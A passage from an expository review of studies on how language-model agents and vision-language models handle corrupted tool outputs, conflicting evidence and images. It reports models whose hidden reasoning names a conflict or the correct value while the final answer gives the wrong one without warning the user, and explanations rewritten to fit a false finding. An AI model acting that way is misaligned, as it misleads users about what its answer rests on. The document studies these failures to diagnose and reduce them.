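The override rates are the clearer sign of overreliance, because the models usually answered those questions correctly without the tool. The gap between the two rates is widest for the sub-agent and narrowest for code, where the models solved 85% of the problems unaided. Four GPT models solved 85–94% of the code problems unaided, but adopted the wrong number on 49–60% of the ones they could solve.

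A model that resisted errors from one tool could still adopt errors from another. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the milder code errors but 67.7% of the plausible search errors. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the rates were 8.3% and 41.1%.

### Which errors agents catch

Half of the corrupted numbers had the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. On problems the models could solve, they adopted 15.5% of the milder errors with the wrong sign and 50.9% of those with the right sign. The average of 33.5% combines errors that are easy to spot with harder ones, so a real fault that doesn't change the sign could mislead the models more often than the average suggests.

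The type of calculation also mattered. Models adopted 13% of the wrong numbers for addition and 57% for logarithms, which are harder to check mentally. On exponentiation, seven of the 14 models adopted 48–50% of the wrong numbers. A model would adopt about that share by rejecting only the negative numbers, which can't be powers of a positive number.

For web searches, adoption was 60% for facts that never change and 77% for fast-changing ones. But on questions the models could answer unaided, it was 54% to 56% for every type of fact. This suggests that adoption was higher for changing facts mainly because the models knew fewer of the answers. Models sometimes abandoned even settled facts. All 14 knew without the tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results.

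### Stronger models and longer tasks

Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the tool returned a plausible false answer, these models adopted it 49–59% of the time. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they adopted it 33–40% of the time. This override rate is lower than the 56% average in the main test, but each model had only one attempt per question, and the confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%. The researchers did not test these four models with the other tools.

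Longer tasks gave mixed results. When seven models answered questions about long documents using a sub-agent's report, they adopted its false claim 94.7% of the time, with an override rate of 91.9%. The questions had four options and the models answered only 40% of them correctly without the report, so many of the answers counted as known were probably lucky guesses, which makes the override rate less alarming. On math word problems, the override rate was 21.4%, although none of the errors changed the sign.

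Errors also combined when a task needed two tools. Six models had to look up a literary fact, convert it to a number and do a calculation. Accuracy was above 98% when the tool outputs were correct, but fell to 20–26% when both tools returned errors.

### The same content from a tool or from a user

To find out whether the route matters, Yang and colleagues gave six models the same corrupted content in three ways: as the output of a tool call, as something the user had found, and as text under the heading "Context". The adoption rates were:

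| Content | From a tool | From the user | Under "Context" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Calculated numbers | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The model almost never included wrong numbers in its answer when a user supplied them, but it did in two out of five cases when they came from the code tool. For searches and summaries, it made little difference whether the information came from a user or a tool.

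The researchers caution that the conditions also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange unfolded. The instructions matter too, because the prompt with the code tool said "Use the tool to solve the problem", while the version without a tool said "Solve the problem yourself". If the user and "Context" conditions used the second version, as they probably did, the models were told to ignore the supplied number and were able to do so. Jeripity Venkata's results with documents showed that such an instruction can have a strong effect.

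The summary task had a similar pair of instructions, but the route hardly mattered there. This may be because models usually could not summarise the documents correctly from memory, so they had little to rely on when told to work alone. A fairer comparison would keep the instruction the same and change only the source of the number.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports the opposite effect in a small medical test. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then received a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned a correct answer in one of 13 cases after the tool output and in ten of 13 after the radiologist's supposed statement. For the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the two rates were nearly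 the same, at 83% and 89%.

Roy and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the word "radiologist" alone. The model received the statement unasked and in prose, but it had to request the tool's finding, which came as structured data. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, and these counted as resisting the error. In the other eight, it gave up its correct answer three times.

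Together, the two studies give no general ranking of tools and people. A model can check a user's arithmetic by redoing the sum, but it has no equally decisive way to check an expert's reading of an X-ray.

A tool's report can also override what a vision-language model sees in an image. An object detector's report can be false, unlike the boxes and crops in the earlier image tests. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B pictures of plainly visible objects, along with a detector's text report. The model gave an average probability of 0.993 that the object was visible when the report agreed with the picture, but 0.142 when the report contradicted it. Prompting the model to distrust such reports raised the second figure only to 0.461.

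### Conflicts that never reach the user

Agents often behave differently when a tool's output is wrong, even if they repeat the error in their answer. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, nearly every model made more tool calls with corrupted outputs than with correct ones. Rerunning a calculation did not expose the fault, because the researchers applied the same distortion each time.

The reasoning that some models write before answering gives more direct evidence. Two Qwen models make all of it available. The table covers only runs in which they adopted the milder code errors or the plausible search errors:

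| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the correct value | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |

In most of the code runs, the model wrote down the right number but still reported the wrong one. The figures for how often models mentioned a conflict are less exact than those for correct values, because the judge also counted complaints about rounding or formatting. The GPT models mentioned conflicts far less often, in 4–15% of runs, but only summaries of their reasoning are available, and these may omit such mentions.

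Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the search and code answers that adopted an error included a warning. Most of the warnings came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which warned the user in about half of its search cases. Excluding that model, the rate was 1.5%. A user who sees only the final answer would therefore rarely learn that the agent had found a reason to doubt it.

The written reasons in Roy and colleagues' test were even less informative. The models almost never disagreed in writing with the false finding. Claude Opus 5 first described the two halves of a patient's diaphragm as normally curved. After it was given the statement attributed to a radiologist, it wrote that the same image showed a loss of that curve. Someone reading only the second explanation would think the model had based its answer on the picture.

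### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt with six models. One told the model to compare the output with what it already knew, another to check a conflicting output in a different way, and the third to tell the user about conflicts. For each tool, the table gives accuracy with correct outputs and adoption of the milder or more plausible errors:

| Measure | No addition | Compare | Check another way | Tell the user |
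|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The researchers prefer the instruction to check another way, because it reduced adoption without lowering accuracy on average. Adoption fell further for searches and summaries under the instruction to compare, but accuracy also fell somewhat. Almost all of the accuracy drop in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models' accuracy hardly changed, so the instruction to compare may be a better choice for search than the average suggests.

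The effects also differed between models using the same tool. Telling GPT-5.4-nano to check another way cut the rate at which it adopted code errors from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma-4-31B's rate stayed at about 20%.

Labels on search results helped less. When the prompt told the models to consider a reliability label, average adoption was 70.3% for results marked "Low" and 74.9% for those marked "High", against 75.4% with no label. Source names such as Reuters or Reddit lowered adoption only to 71–72%. Without an instruction to consider them, the labels had no reliable effect.

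An explicit report of failure can work much better than a reliability label. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the agent never invented a value under a prompt resembling real use when the tool reported a server error or a timeout. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, the agent supplied one anyway in 45.3% of cases. The comparison with reliability labels is loose, because a failed call gives the agent no value to adopt. Tool developers can still avoid reporting success when the value is missing.

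Training helped little. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on examples of successful searches, on pairs of responses in which the preferred one resisted an error, or with rewards for correct answers. The preference pairs lowered adoption in all three models, but by at most 4.7 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on successful searches with correct results raised its adoption by 12 points and lowered its accuracy by 11. The training sets were small, with 194 to 258 example searches and 327 preference pairs, so more extensive training might still work.

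### Models that overrule correct outputs

In *When to Trust Tools?* (April 2026), Xu, Ji and colleagues found the opposite mistake in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. The code outputs were genuine. In one example, a model had to find the square of the smallest distance from the origin to the curve *y* = *x*²/2 − 9. The code returned the correct answer, 17, but the model kept the 18 it had reached by its own reasoning.

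The researchers had a language model review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40–60% of the wrong solutions, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the code's output, and in over half of these the solving model kept its own result. In each of the 16 pairings of four models with four question sets, at least 15% of the errors came from ignoring a correct output.

These figures are shares of wrong answers, so they do not measure how often the models ignore correct outputs. Suppose a model's own answer contradicts a correct tool output in 100 cases, and the model follows the tool in 90 of them and keeps its own answer in 10. All 10 errors come from ignoring the tool, even though the model followed it 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues' rates are shares of the cases in which the agent received a corrupted output, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

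The source of the errors differed as well. In Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test, the code usually needed only one operation, and the researchers corrupted its output afterwards. In a competition problem, the program can run perfectly and still give the wrong answer because the model wrote the wrong code. Some distrust is then useful. Xu, Ji and colleagues found this when they built a remedy that measures how confident the model was in its code:

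confidence = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Here *p*ᵢ is the highest probability that the model gave to any token at position *i* of the code. If the confidence is at least 0.96, the system adds a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it adds one telling the model to reconsider. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points across the models. Results were worse when the threshold was very high, or so low that the models always trusted the output.

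Prompts and training may account for more of the difference. The prompt for the two SimpleTIR models described the code's result as "only auxiliary" and left them free to disbelieve it. Several other models' prompts had no such line, so wording is at most part of the explanation. All of these models had also learned to reason at length, which gives them their own answer to keep when the code's result differs. This fits Yang and colleagues' results, where the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B adopted 19.2% of the milder code errors and the ordinary version 37.9%.

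Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, found that models sometimes reject a correct answer from a tool and sometimes reject a correct answer from memory. They asked seven models each question twice, first using only memory and then using only tools, and had the model choose when the two answers differed. *Memory bias* is the share of cases in which the model's final answer is wrong although the tool-based answer was right, and *tool bias* is the share in which it is wrong although the answer from memory was right. For the four larger models, both figures were between 36% and 44%. For the three smaller ones, tool bias was close to zero and memory bias was between 16% and 51%.

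The published bias figures may not measure what their definitions describe. For six of the seven models, the two biases add up exactly to the percentage of questions on which memory and tools agreed (for GPT-4o, 41.7% + 41.9% = 83.6%). There is no reason to expect this of error rates on questions where the answers differ.

The same paper also reports a simpler and more useful count of how often only one of a model's two answers was correct. For GPT-4o, only the tool-based answer was correct on 7.2% of questions, and only the answer from memory on 2.7%. For QwQ, a model with 32 billion parameters, those figures were 5.6% and 33.4%. A model that uses its tools this badly would do better to keep its answer from memory when the two differ.

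More capable models do not always choose better between a tool's output and their own reasoning. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items by their links to other items, such as scientific papers by their citations. The agents adopted almost all of its output, and stronger models did so more completely, although they had better alternatives of their own. In Yang and colleagues' test, larger models generally adopted fewer errors, but not with every tool.

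### The same agent without any evidence

A drop in accuracy when a tool misleads the agent does not show whether the agent would have been better off without the tool. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, June 2026) added the missing comparison by varying only what the tool returned: reliable evidence, misleading evidence or no task evidence. The prompt, the available actions and the limit of eight steps stayed the same. Removing the tool would also have changed the prompt and the available actions.

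They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, and FEVER, which asks whether evidence supports a claim. For misleading evidence, they returned paragraphs from the wrong pages. They also ran a small trial with a calculator that gave wrong results. HotpotQA scores give partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one, and the others are plain accuracy:

| Task | Model | Reliable | None | Misleading | Break-even share |
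|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 73% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 56% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 93% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 21% |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 23% |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 39% |
| Calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 45% |

In every row, misleading evidence was worse than none. The last column, which follows from the scores, shows how often the tool could mislead the agent before the agent would do better without it:

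break-even share = (reliable − none) ÷ (reliable − misleading)

A more knowledgeable model gains less from accurate tool outputs and can lose more from misleading ones. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o would do better without search if more than about a fifth of the tasks had misleading results, while Llama-3.1-8B, which could answer almost nothing alone, would still benefit from search if 90% did. These estimates assume that the evidence on each task is either all reliable or all misleading.

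Not all the low scores come from the model believing something false. With misleading paragraphs, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its eight steps, so it may often have searched until it ran out of steps. The calculator trial is clearer on this point because the tool returned definite wrong numbers, but it covered only 100 problems and one model. All the models are old by late-2026 standards.

Agents could recover if the misleading evidence stopped. When only the first search returned misleading evidence, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 22.3 without evidence. The more often this model expressed doubt after its first search, the more likely it was to fail.

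Zhang, Wan and colleagues also tried repeating each query and rejecting inconsistent outputs. With Qwen2.5-7B and heavy corruption, this check caught nearly all the bad outputs, but scores improved only modestly. Once the system had rejected the evidence, the model had to answer from memory, which was often not good enough on HotpotQA.

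## Telling a failure to perceive from a failure to use

A model that reports four legs on a five-legged dog may have gone wrong in one of two ways. In a *perception failure*, it did not extract the decisive detail, the fifth leg, from the picture. In *prior dominance*, it extracted the detail but still gave the prior answer. The difference matters when repairing the model, because a sharper picture may cure a perception failure but will do little for a model that already has the detail and answers from memory.

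A wrong answer on a conflict item doesn't show whether the model failed to perceive the evidence or failed to use it, since either failure produces the usual answer, "four". Some researchers infer prior dominance from the pattern of errors. In CounterCount, 77% of the wrong answers on edited images gave the usual count, and Alzahrani and colleagues argue that if the models were merely bad at counting, their errors would spread across different numbers. This assumes that a model that sees poorly guesses more or less at random, but a model that guesses well would pick the usual count.

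### Why poor sight leads to the usual answer

Suppose a model expects 5% of the dogs it is asked about to have five legs and the rest to have four, so the odds of five against four are 5 to 95. The picture is blurred, and what the model can make out is five times as probable for a five-legged dog as for a four-legged one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

odds of five legs = (5 ÷ 95) × 5 = 25 ÷ 95

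probability of five legs = 25 ÷ (25 + 95) = 21%

"Four" is still the best guess, at 79% probability, even though the picture pointed towards five. A model that reasons this way has used all the evidence it extracted from the picture, but it extracted too little. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will say "four" for every picture this unclear, and all its errors will be prior answers.

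A mixture of clear and unclear pictures could produce scores much like the real ones. In an invented example, half of the edited pictures favour five legs over four by 100 to 1, and the other half by 5 to 1. On the clear half, the probability of five legs rises to 84% and the model answers five. On the unclear half, it answers four. Its accuracy on the edited pictures and its prior-following rate are then both 50%, not far from the CounterCount averages of 49.5% and 39.1%. The pattern of errors therefore cannot rule out this explanation, though the example does not show that the models work this way.

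The same arithmetic applies to warnings. If a warning about altered pictures raises the probability the model assigns to a fifth leg from 5% to 30%, the blurred picture now raises it to 68%, and the model answers five without seeing any better. People answered nearly all of the edited CounterCount questions correctly, but that doesn't show whether a model's errors come from failing to perceive the edit or failing to use it, since a model may retain less of the picture than people do.

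Relying on expectations in this way is a normal part of vision. *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026) explains that an image alone often fits several possible scenes, so prior knowledge has to decide between them. Some evidence suggests that vision-language models do something similar. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) describes a model's preference between two answers, in log-odds, as the sum of its preference without evidence, the evidence from a text and the evidence from an image. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) fits a similar sum to three older open models. The strength of the prior predicted their answers in nearly every version of the analysis, and the precision of the image evidence did so for two of the three models. Letting the two factors interact hardly improved the predictions, as one would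 expect if their effects simply add.

### Tests from outside the model

Several tests can help separate the two failures without access to the model's weights:

| Test | Result that suggests a perception failure | Result that suggests prior dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same detail on a subject with no usual count | The model miscounts there too | The model counts correctly there |
| Replace the image with a text description | The model reports the unusual count from the text | The model gives the usual count even from the text |
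| Ask the model to locate each part | It misses the extra part | It marks the extra part and still gives the usual count |
| Enlarge the detail | The answer becomes correct | The answer stays the same |

These results need careful reading because models also miscount things that have no usual number. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested counting with black stones on a Go board. During training, one model learned to count to 99 in text but saw at most 49 stones in pictures. It then counted perfectly in text, but its accuracy on boards with 50 or more stones fell almost to zero.

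A model can be right about an invented animal and wrong about a five-legged dog even if it sees both equally badly. If the invented animal could as easily have four legs as five, blurred evidence of 5 to 1 gives five legs a probability of 83%, so the model would answer five. The same evidence would not outweigh its expectation that a dog has four legs, so it would answer four for the dog. The size of the difference in accuracy is more informative. A model that is right about 99 of 100 invented animals probably has evidence of around 99 to 1, enough to outweigh a 5% expectation that the dog has five legs. If it still answers four for the dog, poor perception is an unlikely explanation, unless it expects four legs much more strongly than assumed here.

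A text description shows whether the model will report an unusual count at all. It can't show whether the model fails to perceive the image or fails to use what it perceives, because a model with either problem may answer correctly from text. Enlarging the detail can also mislead. A crop may improve the answer by removing surroundings that prompt the usual count, rather than by making the detail easier to see. If the answer doesn't improve, as with most of the open models that Sun and colleagues tested, the model may still be unable to make out the enlarged detail.

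Locating the parts comes closest to a direct check of perception, but for colours a simple question can serve the same purpose. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) asks a model what colour a recoloured strawberry is "here" and what colour strawberries usually are. The analysis includes only the objects for which the model gives both expected answers, so the model can report the altered colour in every case analysed.

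### The See, Think, Use protocol

In November 2026, Ding and colleagues combined several of these checks in one protocol. They tested two small open models from 2025, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. The tests included 332 counting questions about edited images from *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, the collection with the extra legs and logo stripes.

Each question comes with two further requests, which the researchers call probes. The localisation probe asks the model to draw a box around every instance of the thing in question, such as every leg. On counting questions, the boxes are right if their number equals the true count. The text probe asks the original question with a sentence in place of the image. The sentence names the object, mentions that someone edited the picture and gives the count. With the answer to the original question, this makes five possible outcomes:

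| Outcome | Boxes | Answer from the text | Answer from the image | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Right | Any | Right | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Right without seeing | Wrong | Any | Right | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| Seen but not used | Right | Right | Wrong | 26.5% | 3.6% |
| Thinking error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Seeing error | Wrong | Any | Wrong | 69.3% | 88.6% |

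Both models answered every question correctly from the text, so they had no difficulty reporting an unusual count when a sentence supplied it.

Qwen3-VL-8B's errors look mostly perceptual, but the protocol checks the boxes first, so it counts a question only as a seeing error even if the model would also have failed to use what it saw. Perceiving the detail made little difference to the answer. The model drew the right number of boxes on 28.6% of the questions and answered only 7% of those correctly (2.1 ÷ 28.6), compared with 3% of the questions where it drew the wrong number.

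The split also depends on how many visual tokens the model receives for each image, and raising the limit turned some perception failures into failures of use. The figures above come from the lowest setting, which allows at most 256 tokens per image. When the researchers allowed 1,024 to 2,560, the share of questions with the right number of boxes rose from 28.6% to 43.7%, but accuracy rose only from 4.2% to 8.1%. At the higher setting, the model therefore drew the right number of boxes but still answered wrongly on at least 35.6% of the questions.

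### Measuring use across a pair

To measure use, the researchers compare a model's boxes and answers across a matched pair:

USE = P(the two answers differ | the model's boxes on the two images differ)

On counting questions, two sets of boxes count as different if they contain different numbers of boxes. If the number of boxes changes in 100 image pairs and the answer changes in 11 of them, USE is 11%. The question is the same for both images in a pair, so a preference created by its wording cannot explain a difference between the answers. Unlike the bypass rate, USE needs no answer key, because it compares the model's answers with the model's own boxes.

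One of the pairs shows a pig. The pig has four legs in the ordinary picture, and the model answers four. An editor has added a fifth leg in the other picture. The model's boxes mark all five legs, but it still answers four. It answers five when given a sentence saying that the pig has five legs. The protocol therefore classifies the error as seen but not used, and the pair counts against USE because the boxes changed but the answer did not.

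The researchers contrast this with a case where a person has been removed from a photograph, but the model still draws a box where the person was and says the person is there. Neither the boxes nor the answer changed, so this is a failure to perceive. An ordinary test would mark both this answer and the previous one wrong without showing the difference.

On the edited counting images, USE was 10.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 24.6% for InternVL3.5-8B and 19.6% for Qwen3-VL-32B. On photographs with an object edited out, it was 92.2%, 78.0% and 84.2% respectively. So the models usually followed their own boxes when asked whether an object was present, but seldom did when the image contradicted a familiar count.

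Reasoning before answering raised USE on the counting images only to 13.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 30.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. On the photographs with removed objects, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score to 85.9%. In the written reasoning, the missing object was sometimes inferred from the rest of the scene, such as a horse from a mounted police officer.

### Locating the parts before answering

The researchers then placed the model's own boxes in the prompt before the question. USE on the counting images rose to 61–65% for all three models. With the larger image setting, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the edited images rose from 8.1% to 29.8%. Showing the model the full image and a crop around its boxes left its accuracy at 8.1%.

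This supports the view that the model had the information and was not using it. But the boxes also turn a visual task into a textual one, since the model can count the list entries without using the image again. The model may have improved because it relies more on written evidence than on visual evidence, not because it started using what was in the image. Even so, it did not always follow the list. It drew the right number of boxes on 43.7% of the questions, so on at least 14% it had a correct list in its prompt and still answered incorrectly.

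InternVL3.5-8B followed its boxes more often too, but its accuracy fell from 10.5% to 7.2% because its boxes were usually wrong. Qwen3-VL-8B had the same problem when it drew boxes around objects that were no longer there. It was right about 46.7% of those objects when it answered directly, but about none of them when its boxes were in the prompt. Locating the parts first therefore helps only if the model locates them well.

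### Why the grey image gave the wrong impression

A common way to check whether a model uses an image is to replace the image with a plain grey one. If the answer changes, the image seems to have mattered. The grey image changed 94.6% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers about the edited counting images and 50.3% of its answers about the photographs with removed objects. By this measure, the model relied more on the counting images, but USE gives the opposite ranking.

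The picture prompts the model to recall the animal's usual number of legs. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the usual count 75.9% of the time when shown the edited picture, but only 16.6% of the time without an image. A question about "this animal" doesn't identify the animal, so the model needs the picture to know that it is a pig. The model used the image to identify the pig and then answered from memory, so removing the image changed the answer even though the model had never based it on the number of legs shown.

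The result also limits what a blank image can show. *To See or To Please* distinguishes a model that doesn't detect that an image is blank from one that detects it and answers anyway. Neither finding shows whether the model would detect a fifth leg on the pig. Testing that requires a control image that keeps the pig and changes only its legs.

### Errors in the boxes

On counting questions, the localisation probe checks only the number of boxes, so a model that misses one leg and boxes the tail still passes. Some of the 26.5% of questions that count as seen but not used may therefore be lucky counts. A useful control would measure how often the model draws an extra box on an ordinary animal. The researchers also report USE for pairs in which the boxes were right on both images, which is less likely to happen by luck. For Qwen3-VL-8B, USE was even lower on these pairs, at 6.3%.

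Errors in the other direction may be more common. The same model draws the boxes and gives the answer, so a learned expectation that dogs have four legs can affect both. If that expectation leads it to draw four boxes on a five-legged dog, the protocol records a seeing error, although memory is the cause. Many of the boxes drawn for removed objects sit where the object used to be. The researchers call these "ghost boxes", and one possible explanation is that the model draws what it has learned to associate with the scene. Some of the 69.3% could be memory errors recorded as seeing errors.

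A model may also perceive a detail without being able to draw a correct box around it. On V\*, a set of questions about small objects in large photographs, InternVL3.5-8B placed its boxes correctly on only 2.1% of the questions at the larger image setting, but answered 69.6% correctly. It answered only 35.1% correctly without an image, so it was getting information from the pictures that its boxes did not show. Its seeing-error rate of 88.6% on the edited images is therefore a poor estimate of how often it failed to perceive the detail.

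The diagnoses nevertheless have some practical value. The researchers gave each question the remedy matching the probes' diagnosis, a larger image for a seeing error or longer reasoning for a thinking error, then repeated the experiment with the remedies swapped. On V\*, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.6% with the matching remedies and 58.6% with the swapped ones. On the edited counting images, the swap made no clear difference, since neither remedy helps much when a model doesn't use what it sees.

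Even perfect boxes show only that the model can extract the detail on request. The request to box every leg may make the model process the image more closely than it did when it answered the question, so the detail may have played no part in the original answer. The model's internal states give more direct evidence of whether the detail was used.

### Other ways of locating the failure

A model can fail at more stages when a question combines an image with outside knowledge. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on questions such as where a pictured insect is native to. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it had recognised the subject. To pass, it had to answer yes when asked whether the picture showed the correct species and no when asked about three others. A model that always says yes would fail, and one that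 answers at random would pass about 6% of the time (1 ÷ 2⁴).

One model said that a palace in Shenyang was in Beijing. It also rejected the palace's correct name and called it the Forbidden City, so the error began with recognition. Another model recognised a pale tussock moth but wrongly said it lives on the east coast of North America. For cases like this, the researchers repeated the question with the name included. If the model then answered correctly, it knew the fact but had not retrieved it when shown the picture without the name.

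On questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, the models failed to recognise the subject in 9–23% of cases. In another 14–21% they recognised it but answered correctly only when given the name, and in about 37% they failed even with the name. These shares apply only to harder questions, because the researchers removed any question that one of the models could answer without the image. The researchers also call their categories operational, meaning that a label shows which checks a model passed but doesn't establish why it made an error. For example, a model may recognise a moth well enough to pass the check but not well enough to recall where it lives.

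A model can also ignore what it perceives when its stored knowledge doesn't suggest a different answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. They counted a response as correct if it described all the candidates or asked which one the user meant. On their main set of 457 such questions, the models gave a single answer 96–100% of the time.

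When the researchers told the models to list the visible candidates first, the rate of single answers fell to between 10% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 85% for Mistral-Small-3.2. The paper's abstract attributes single-answer rates above 95% to models that had correctly listed the candidates, but in the results those rates come from prompts that did not ask for a list. Better evidence of a failure to use what was seen is that four of the five models still gave a single answer about half the time or more when asked for a list. With marks on the picture and instructions to inspect, judge and then decide, all five gave a single answer at most 12% of the time. Marks alone helped only Gemini much. Some of the single answers may reflect a reasonable guess about which car the user meant, so they are weaker evidence of a fault than saying that a five-legged dog has four legs.

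Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, used 687 pairs of pictures, mostly visual puzzles, in which a small edit changes the answer. Their *collapse rate* covers pairs in which the model gets at least one picture right:

collapse rate = pairs with the same answer to both pictures ÷ pairs with at least one correct answer

Kimi K2.6, an open model, had a collapse rate of 2.9% but solved both pictures in only 41.6% of pairs. It nearly always changed its answer, often to the wrong one. GPT-5.5 had a collapse rate of 5.8% and solved 78.6% of pairs. In some puzzles, the collapse rate fell as the researchers edited more elements and the change became easier to see. This suggests that models repeated some answers because they missed small changes. The researchers acknowledge that the collapse rate cannot separate perception errors from reliance on prior knowledge.

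GPT-5-mini also changed its answer after 40% of edits to parts of the pictures that did not affect the correct answer, compared with 2% for Qwen3.6-Plus. A changed answer therefore does not always show that the model used the evidence. This also applies to USE, which counts any change, including one from four legs to six when the pig has five.

Their clearest evidence of a failure to use comes from showing the two pictures one after the other in the same conversation. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 80.2% of pairs when it saw each picture in a separate conversation, but 49.3% when it saw both in the same one. It could evidently read many of the second pictures, because it had done so in the separate test. The difference was that the conversation already contained the first picture and the model's answer about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly affected, solving 77.1% of pairs in separate conversations and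 76.6% in the same one.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of each picture that the question was about. Depending on the model and the benchmark, this left the answer probabilities almost unchanged for 40–97% of questions. On 83 such questions, a simple classifier reading the output of each model's image encoder distinguished blurred pictures from clear ones 72–79% of the time, but the models' preferred answers changed on only 2–11% of the questions. Zhang reports the difference between these two rates as a gap of 66–71 percentage points.

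That gap overstates the problem, because a classifier that guessed would be right half the time. Even if the encoders had retained nothing about the blur, the gap would be about 0.4 to 0.5. Detecting blur is also different from detecting the detail that decides the answer. If the question is whether there is a spoon in the picture, blurring the spoon doesn't change the correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer may have done nothing wrong.

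### Checks for documents and tool outputs

When the evidence is a document, the researcher can test whether the model finds the relevant detail by asking it, in a separate conversation, to copy the sentence that answers the question. A program then checks the quotation against the document. Suppose an edited paper reports a gain of 2.4 points where the original reported 4.2. If the model copies the sentence with 2.4 but answers 4.2 when asked for the gain, it can find the detail but isn't using it. If it copies an unrelated sentence or answers that the paper gives no figure, it has probably failed to find the detail.

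The model might also "quote" the original sentence with 4.2, which is no longer in the document. This would be the textual counterpart of a ghost box, since the quotation would come from memory rather than from the document. It is easier to catch than a ghost box because a quotation can be checked for an exact match with the text.

Asking for the quotation immediately before the answer, in the same response, may prevent the failure that the researcher wants to measure, because it puts the decisive line directly in front of the model, much as Ding and colleagues did with the boxes. Running the test both ways lets the researcher diagnose the failure separately from testing whether quoting first fixes it. Asking models to list the cars first had mixed results, which suggests that quoting first will help some models more than others.

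An agent may never have called the tool, as in some *ToolFailBench* tasks, so the researcher should first check the log of its tool calls. An error on a task without a valid call is not evidence of how the model reads tool outputs. If the call succeeded, the researcher can ask the model to repeat the value the tool returned. The model is unlikely to misread a short output such as a single number, but a long page of search results needs the same quotation check as a document.

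Sometimes the model's written reasoning makes the extra question unnecessary. In the mathematics problem where the code returned 17 and the model kept its own answer of 18, reasoning that mentioned both numbers would show that the model had read the output. If the reasoning does not mention the output, the model may or may not have read it, since a model can read a value without writing it down.

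## What the model's internal states show

Researchers can study what a model extracts from its input by recording its internal states while it answers the original question. This doesn't require giving the model an extra task. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, and updates them in a series of layers. A picture enters as hundreds of image tokens, followed by the question as text tokens, and the model produces its answer from the activations at the last token.

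Recording or changing activations requires access to the model's weights, so the studies below use open models, most of them small. They do not directly show how closed models such as Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna work.

### Probes, the logit lens and patching

A *linear probe* tests whether a detail is readable from the activations. Researchers record the activations for many pictures, label each picture as, say, blue or not blue, and train a simple classifier on them:

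P(blue) = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*)

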